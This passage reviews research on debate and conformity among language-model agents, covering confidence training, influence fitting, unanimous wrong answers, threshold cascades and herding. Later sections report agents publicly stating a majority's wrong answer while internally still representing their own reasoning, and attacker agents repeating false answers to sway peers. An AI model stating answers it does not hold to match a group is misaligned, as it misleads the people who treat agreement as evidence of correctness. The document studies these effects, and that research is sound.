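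Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained two models with rewards for answering correctly and for stating high confidence (on a scale from 0 to 10) only when they were right. During training, some agents stopped responding to their peers and just gave an answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree". Five copies then debated for five rounds on questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from GPQA and ARC, two science tests that the training did not include.

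| Test | Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 7B | 90.8% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
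| ARC | Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| ARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

Most of the gains over voting are small, and part of them may come from the training itself, which also rewarded correct answers. Stating confidence still seems to help modestly in a more informative comparison, with agents trained only to choose the right answer. When both kinds of agent started from deliberately varied answers, those that stated their confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average.

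Zhu and colleagues also varied the starting answers by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. This selection step improves the set of answers the agents start with rather than how they influence each other. Since the procedure generates ten answers, a fair comparison would be a vote among all ten.

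### Influence that changes with the question

Zhu and colleagues trained agents to give confident peers more weight. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* examines which agents gain influence without such training. Groups of five agents, all running on GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5 14B or Qwen2.5 72B, discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds and stated a probability for every option. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options), CommonsenseQA and BBQ (a test of social bias). Agents in some groups had no special instructions, while in other groups each agent had a communication style, a field of expertise, or a role such as mathematician or careless student.

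The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equation to each question separately. The mean squared error was 0.00198, or a typical error of about 0.04 in a probability. This close fit was easy to achieve because each question has its own 25 free parameters, most of the ten probabilities in an MMLU-Pro answer are probably near zero, and opinions that have already converged hardly move. The error also doesn't measure how well the equation would predict a new discussion of the same question.

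At the equilibrium of the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, each agent's final belief is a weighted average of all the agents' initial beliefs. The researchers found that the fitted weights varied widely between questions, so the discussion did more than compute a fixed average. They therefore compare the group to a mixture of experts, in which a router sets the weight of each model separately for each input.

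Some of this variation must be noise, because estimates of 25 parameters from one short discussion would vary even if the true weights were constant. But the pattern is too regular to be only noise. On MMLU-Pro, features such as the agents' confidence, their roles and their initial agreement with the group explained about 70% of the variation in influence in held-out data. A second statistical model used such features to predict whether an agent was the most influential in its group, and was right about 90% of the time, though always answering "no" in a group of five would be right about 80% of the time. Confidence was measured as one minus the entropy of an agent's first belief as a fraction of the highest possible entropy. Both an agent's absolute confidence and its confidence relative to its peers mattered.

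Confident agents also tended to be more stubborn, and stubborn agents tended to be the most influential. This second link follows partly from the equation, because an agent with s = 0 has no influence on the resting point, however much weight its peers give its beliefs. More competent agents (those whose first belief gave the right answer a higher probability) also gained more influence, but this link was weaker.

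### When a group beats its best member

Giving some agents more influence helps only if they are the right ones. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* turns this into a condition, using the Brier loss: the sum of squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others). A group does better than its best single agent if

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

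The specialisation gain is how much lower the loss would be if the group always used the best agent for each question instead of the best agent overall. Diversity is the weighted average squared distance between each agent's belief and the group's belief. Routing regret is the extra loss from giving weight to agents that are not the best on a question, before counting the benefit of averaging.

Suppose two agents answer two equally common kinds of question, each with two options. Agent A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.5 on the second, and agent B does the reverse. The loss is 2(0.1)² = 0.02 when the right answer gets 0.9 and 2(0.5)² = 0.5 when it gets 0.5, so each agent's average loss is 0.26.

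| | 80% of weight on the better agent | 80% of weight on the worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation gain | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Diversity | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Routing regret | 0.096 | 0.384 |
| Group's loss | 0.065 | 0.353 |
| Loss of the best single agent | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With good routing the group easily beats either agent, and with bad routing it does worse than both. Bad routing happens when the agent that knows less sounds more certain. The condition just rearranges the comparison between the two losses, so it is always correct if the group's belief is such a weighted average. It helps explain why a group did well or badly, but using it to predict the outcome requires knowing which agent is best on each question.

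In the experiments, discussion helped mainly on MMLU-Pro, where it was more accurate than averaging the agents' first beliefs in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, by 0.3 to 3.9 points. It also beat the best fixed weights the researchers could find in 11 of the 12. On CommonsenseQA it beat the fixed weights in only one combination, and on BBQ in five. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini agents without special instructions scored 82.6% on MMLU-Pro after discussion and 82.0% with fixed weights.

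### Consensus among stubborn agents

The agents consistently reached consensus by the final round, even when they started with different opinions. The researchers call this unexpected, because in the Friedkin-Johnsen model stubborn agents with different initial opinions never fully agree.

One explanation is that a single agent resisted changing its stance much more than the others, since a group with only one stubborn member settles on that member's initial stance. This would also fit the finding that a few agents, who tended to be the stubborn ones, had most of the influence.

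It would have to happen fast, however. Suppose one agent stays fixed at 1 and four non-stubborn agents start at 0. If each of the four gives the fixed agent 25% of its weight and divides the rest among the others, they reach only 0.76 after five rounds. If each gives it 70%, they reach 0.998. So consensus within five rounds requires the four to give the fixed agent far more weight than they give each other.

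A shared default stance could also make the agents converge. All five ran on the same model, and the fitted equation had no term for a default, so the fit could have counted movement toward that default as influence between agents. The researchers did not report a control in which agents reconsidered alone.

The analysis of influence excludes 4% of the fitted discussions because their resting points were too sensitive to small errors. This happens when the agents' stubbornness is close to zero, as in a DeGroot group. The equation still describes how the agents converge, but the data barely determine whose first belief most influenced the result.

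### Agreement on wrong answers

Many debate systems stop when all agents agree and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often the agreed answer is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects, then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of each other's reasoning and probabilities.

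The three models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions. On 469 of these, or 23.9%, they ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The rate was 34.8% for law and 12.1% for mathematics. Of the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start, 117, or 5.3%, ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Agreement reached through debate is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between models that haven't yet read each other's answers. Part of the difference must be due to difficulty, since models tend to disagree on hard questions.

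Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong agreements to "social reinforcement", but the counts alone don't show this. The models may share misconceptions from similar training data, or one of them may have made a persuasive but mistaken argument. The counts also don't show that debate made the group less accurate, since a vote on the first answers would have been wrong on many of these questions too. Debate followed by a vote was the most accurate of the methods they compared, ahead of voting alone. Their agents ran on three different models, while Choi and colleagues used copies of one model, which may be why the two studies disagree.

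The agents' stated probabilities often showed uncertainty even when they all voted for the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues average the three models' probabilities for each option, then keep every option above a threshold. They use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from questions with known answers so that the options kept include the right one about 95% of the time. If one option remains, the system acts on it; otherwise, it passes the question to a person. More than one option remained for 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right answers.

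A simple rule that flags any question where the top average probability is below 0.95 did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. Results varied by subject. In law, conformal prediction kept any option with an average probability of at least 0.003, so it flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements and 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements.

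### How human groups compare

Groups of people converge much less. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,832 people in the United States and put them in 708 groups of four, and each group discussed one of 107 contested topics. Participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale from -2.5 to 2.5 before and after three rounds of discussion. In each round, they wrote a short post and then chatted for four minutes with a group member they had not yet met.

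The researchers then replaced each person with a language model given that person's demographic details, first opinion, written reasons and first post. They measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of a group's opinions, in both the posts and the private ratings. The average change was close to zero for people but clearly negative for the language models, so the simulated groups converged much more than the real ones.

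The comparison of convergence covers seven topics with a known answer, such as whether the planets' positions at a person's birth can influence their personality. Models that play believers in astrology may drift toward the scientific view whatever their partners say, as the ChatGPT agents in Chuang's 2023 study did. Some of the extra convergence could therefore be drift toward a default stance. Having simulated participants rate their opinions repeatedly without talking to anyone would measure this drift.

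Errors also accumulated over a conversation. When GPT-5 mini predicted a person's next message from the real conversation so far, the predicted stance was off by 1.04 points on average. When simulated participants responded to each other's messages instead, the error rose to 1.28.

Further training reduced the gap between simulated and human groups. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on messages that participants had written, either to imitate them or to prefer them to the model's own. On topics left out of the training, the error in full simulated conversations fell from 1.68 to 1.47 with imitation and to 1.36 with preference training. The groups' convergence also moved much closer to that of people, although the training rewarded only single messages and never measured the spread of a group's opinions. Training on how people write was enough to weaken the original model's strong convergence,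 so that convergence is not a fixed property of language models in conversation.

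## Conformity cascades

In a cascade, each agent that changes its answer makes the next one more likely to change, so a single switch can spread through a whole group. Averaging with constant weights can't produce this, because a listener responds to each peer's change in fixed proportion. If one peer's stance rises by 0.2, the listener's next stance rises by 0.2 times the weight it gives that peer, regardless of the other agents' stances.

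Suppose five agents all oppose a claim at -1, each giving equal weight to its own opinion and everyone else's, and one of them switches to 1. After one round all five are at -0.6, and they stay there. If two had switched, the group would have settled at -0.2. Each switch raises the final opinion by 0.4, and none triggers another. A single stubborn participant can pull an averaging group to its own stance, but it does so gradually, without a tipping point.

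A cascade requires agents to respond to others by changing their opinions abruptly rather than gradually. In the threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, an agent switches once a certain number of others have switched. Suppose A switches unprompted, B switches after one other agent has, C after two, D after three and E after four. The table shows who has switched after each round, first in this group and then with one link in the chain removed in two different ways.

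| Round | Original group | C needs three switches, not two | C can't hear A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | A |
| 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | A, B | A, B |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B | A, B |

Raising C's threshold by one increases the average threshold of B through E only from 2.5 to 2.75, but it cuts the number of agents that switch from five to two. A group's average openness to influence is therefore a poor predictor of how far a cascade will spread.

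Because a language model's answers vary, its threshold is a steep rise in the probability of saying yes, not an exact number of peers. If agents reconsider every round and each one's chance of saying yes equals the share of its peers who do, the expected share stays constant, as in the martingale of the counting model. With an S-shaped curve, the chance might instead be 10% when 30% of peers say yes and 90% when 70% do. A 30% share then tends to shrink and a 70% share tends to grow, with a tipping point somewhere in between.

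### The measured adoption curve

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measures this curve in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B. The researchers gave each model a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the rest had not weighed in, and asked it to adopt or decline the claim. A forecast suits this test because the model can't look up the answer, and changing the temperature makes the claim more or less plausible. The researchers calculated the probability of adoption from the model's scores for the two possible replies, and defined the threshold as the number of endorsing peers at which this probability passes 50%.

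The curves were S-shaped, and less plausible claims had higher thresholds.

| Model and claim | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, temperature of 22, 35 or 45°C | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute of 35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The source and the agent's disposition mattered too. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature after 3 endorsements from peers who were professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 from peers known for spreading rumours. With a credulous persona it adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement, and with a sceptical persona it never adopted any. The separate effects of claim, source and disposition, added together, explained 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest that all three work through one quantity, how well the claim fits what the model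 already believes.

The S shape is less informative than the shifts in the threshold. The formula that converts the two scores into a probability would produce an S-shaped curve even if the model's preference for adopting rose in equal steps with each peer. The standard persona also included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which comes close to prescribing a threshold.

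Hao and colleagues found a similar jump in GPT-4o without a persona. They took 250 exam questions that it had answered wrongly and showed it the answers of four constructed peers. With no correct peer, GPT-4o's second answer was right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. The largest rise came with the second correct peer, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority.

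Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network, with 15% of them believing the claim at the start. Plausible claims spread widely and implausible ones did not. Claims of intermediate plausibility spread widely in some runs and very little in others with the same settings, as expected if there is a tipping point. Claims also spread further on clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to know each other, than on random networks with the same number of connections. With Qwen and a forecast of 36°C, an average of 67% of agents believed the claim at the end on clustered networks, compared with 43% on random ones. Clustering helps claims spread because an agent is more likely to have several believing neighbours at once.

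These runs favour spreading in one respect, because undecided agents got a new chance to adopt the claim at every step and no agent could drop it. An agent with only a 10% chance of adopting the claim at each of 15 steps would have a 79% chance of adopting it by the end.

In a further experiment, agents could also abandon the claim. The researchers raised the share of permanent believers from zero to 40% and then lowered it again. Groups generally adopted a claim only under considerable pressure, but once they agreed, they kept agreeing after the last permanent believer had gone. The area between the rising and falling curves measures this difference. For Qwen, it was 0.067 for the plausible temperature, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one.

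The experiment shows that consensus is easier to keep than to establish. The abstract concludes that consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, but the researchers only withdrew support. They never added agents who permanently rejected the claim, so they didn't measure how much opposition would undo the consensus. An averaging group would also keep its consensus after the permanent believers left, so this persistence isn't evidence of a threshold. The evidence for a threshold is in the rising curve, because even one permanent believer would eventually convert an averaging group.

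### Testing the rule on groups

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested an S-shaped rule on groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each agent chose between two answers to a maths problem or a political statement, and its prompt separated the messages it received from friendly and unfriendly connections. The rule adds the neighbours' current answers, weighted differently for the two kinds of connection, to the agent's own leaning, which is estimated from its persona and the question. An S-shaped function converts the total into the probability that the agent chooses a given answer.

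On questions left out of the fitting, the S-shaped rule scored 75 to 86% at predicting the next answer, on a measure that weights changed and unchanged answers equally. Always predicting no change scores 50% on this measure, and a rule in which agents follow the average of the whole group scored 54 to 74%. Given only the starting answers, the S-shaped rule scored 61 to 77% over the eight rounds, compared with 53 to 65% for predicting no change.

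The main comparison shows that the pattern of connections matters. It doesn't show that a threshold works better than averaging, because it leaves out DeGroot's equation. But the fitted influence was strong enough for a slight lean to grow into a large majority, which can't happen under averaging and did happen in Fadel and colleagues' groups.

A threshold measured in one setting may not hold in another. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked Mistral 7B whether it would share a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed had supported it. The model shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had supported it, but 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Its threshold was neither a fixed share of contacts nor, in general, a fixed number. Predictions of how far posts would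 spread were accurate when the researchers measured the model's response separately for each number of contacts, but often wrong when they averaged the response across those numbers.

This is a problem for the simulations of Banerjee and Moghaddas, which converted the number of believers in every neighbourhood into a count out of ten. For example, an agent with two believers among its five neighbours was told that four of its ten peers believed the claim.

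A cascade also needs feedback, meaning that each agent's response changes what later agents see. Many conformity experiments leave this out. They show a model a fixed set of invented answers, which measures only how strongly it responds to peers. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) included feedback in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. In turn, each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of agents saw no recommendation counts, eight saw the running counts, and another eight saw the running counts with the songs sorted by them.

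Populations with the same starting conditions made different songs popular. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the population that saw no counts did. In the human experiment that inspired the design, popularity moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in the second half of 15 of 16 populations. The language models did not show this correction consistently, though the comparison is loose because people listened to the songs and downloaded them.

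These results don't require a threshold, because early luck would also have a lasting effect if agents copied earlier recommendations in proportion to their number.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

When an agent in a discussion changes its answer, the cause may be the number of peers who disagree (conformity) or their reasons (persuasion). It may also have changed its answer if asked to think again alone (self-reflection), or if asked exactly the same thing twice (random variation). Each cause calls for a different test:

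| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the identical prompt |
| Self-reflection | Ask the agent to reconsider without showing it any peers |
| Conformity | Show the peers' answers without their reasons |
| Persuasion | Add reasons while keeping the peers' answers the same |

Hao and colleagues ran the last three tests side by side, each starting from the same first answer. Their 37% for self-reflection and 29% for conformity can't be added, because the conformity figure excludes pairs in which the agent changed its answer on its own. Conformity occurred in 960 of the remaining 3,277 pairs, or 18.5% of all 5,200.

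| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both tests, but took a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

All these pairs come from the 1,040 of 4,900 questions on which the five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and the data were complete. The rates would be lower on questions where the agents agreed from the start.

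Showing agents their peers' answers increased the total number of changes by less than the conformity figure suggests. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 pairs when they saw their peers' answers and in 1,923 when they reconsidered alone, a difference of about 10 percentage points. In 1,094 pairs, agents changed only after seeing their peers' answers, but in 581 they changed only when reconsidering alone. Some of those 581 agents may have kept their answer in the first condition because a peer shared it. This effect was stronger in Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74% of its answers when reconsidering alone and only 48% after seeing its peers' answers.

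Some of the apparent conformity must be random variation. On a harder science test, three identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. When the prompt included its previous answer, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of answers if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider. An agent that kept its answer in one solitary test might therefore have changed it in a second. Because the peers were copies of the same model, a random change would often match an answer that one of them had given and be counted as conformity. Running the solitary test twice would show how often this happens.

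To study persuasion, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from one peer and varied what accompanied the answer. They presented the correct answer to the agent as its own earlier answer, without saying that it was correct. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so agents were misled more often than in ordinary debate.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
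|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer, with a statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer, with general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer, with plausible but mistaken reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Specific reasoning misled all three models more than general text did. But GPT-4o also adopted the wrong answer more often when the message merely resembled an argument, so a model that changes its answer after a long explanation may not be responding to the explanation's content.

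### Private and stated answers

An agent may also change what it tells the group while its own judgement stays the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) draws on social psychology's distinction between normative influence, where a person conforms to gain a group's acceptance, and informational influence, where a person treats other people's judgements as evidence. Normative influence mainly affects public behaviour, while informational influence can change what a person privately believes.

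In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the model for signs of its original judgement. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation writes "Spain". The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

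The researchers applied the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce, at the point where the second answer began. They measured how often the middle step was among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. They had fixed the hypotheses and the network layers to examine before running these tests. In a second version, they hid the model's first answer from it. The table shows the share of agents that gave in and, for those agents, the reading for the original premise.

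| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise reading | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

A reading of 0.85 means the premise's rate of reaching the top 100 was 85 percentage points higher than the unrelated place's. When the first answer was visible, three of the four models clearly still represented their premise while stating the majority's answer, and all four did when it was hidden. A model can therefore work out the premise again from the question while giving an answer that doesn't follow from it. Hiding the first answer also made three of the models give in more often, as Kumaran and colleagues found with an older Gemma model, but it made Llama give in less often.

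Ni and Zou point out that a model can represent a premise without believing it. Reading the question may be enough to activate "Spain", even in a model that has accepted the wrong answer. A low reading is also hard to interpret, because when a coordinator ordered agents to give the wrong answer whatever they believed, the reading for the premise nearly vanished in three of the models, although nobody had argued against it. The Sagrada Familia question is only an illustration. Agents hardly ever gave in about capital cities, so the results come mostly from questions about birthplaces and universities.

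Ni and Zou also tested whether the original premise could still affect the answers of agents that had given in. They added the internal pattern for that premise to the model's activity. The original answer then became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the pattern for an unrelated place. For the 27B model, the uncertainty ranges for these two results meet. Adding the premise's pattern had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The test was exploratory, and they chose the most effective strength for the added pattern after seeing the results.

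Agents can also accept a false answer privately without endorsing it publicly. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while some of them, the attackers, kept repeating a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every ordinary agent for its answer. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. At the end, 60.5% of them privately held the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one attacker and 0.6% with none. When a follow-up asked for their own view, the agents repeated 86% of their false answers, so most of those answers were not just summaries of the discussion.

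The private answers look like a cascade. An agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9% when no other ordinary agent had privately switched and 66% when at least five had. But agents couldn't see each other's private answers, and those who privately held the false answer endorsed it in only about a third of their messages. Some of the increase probably has a common cause, such as a false answer so easy to believe that many agents adopt it independently.

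In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), by contrast, public agreement hid private opposition. In each group of 20 agents, 16 held private beliefs opposed to the group's norm. Across eight models, agents publicly conformed 64 to 94% of the time, and cascades were rare. The experimenters assigned the private beliefs, whereas the agents in Huang and colleagues' study formed their own and could revise them, which may explain the opposite pattern.

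### Two opinions for each agent

Either kind of gap is a problem for a model with one opinion variable, x. If x comes from an agent's messages, an agent that gives in only publicly looks persuaded, and x misses most of the change that Huang and colleagues found. If x comes from private answers, the equation makes agents respond to opinions they never heard.

The alternative is to give each agent a private stance x and a stated stance y:

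x(t+1) = a·x(t) + p·ȳ(t) + s·x(0) + d·b

y(t+1) = (1 - c)·x(t+1) + c·ȳ(t)

Here ȳ is the average of what the others state, and c, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to match it. Ni and Zou cite a model that separates private from expressed opinions and reproduces the results of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers to match a unanimous group.

This model can also produce a cascade if agents can only say yes (1) or no (-1) and each says whichever is closer to y. With four others and c = 0.5, an agent says yes if its private stance is at least 1 - n/2, where n is the number of others who say yes. Suppose A to E have private stances of 1, 0.6, 0.1, -0.4 and -0.9, and p is zero, so these stances don't change. B, C, D and E then need 1, 2, 3 and 4 others to say yes, the same thresholds as in the earlier example. A says yes first and the others follow one by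 one, although D and E still privately disagree and the average private stance is only 0.08. If C's private stance were -0.1, the cascade would stop after A and B.

The consensus is also fragile. If A goes back to no, E hears only three others say yes and goes back too, followed by D, C and B. But if the private stances had first moved halfway toward the group's stated yes, to 1, 0.8, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.05, A's return to no would not change anyone else's answer. The messages before A's return are the same in both cases, so a researcher could tell which consensus would last only by questioning the participants privately, outside the discussion.
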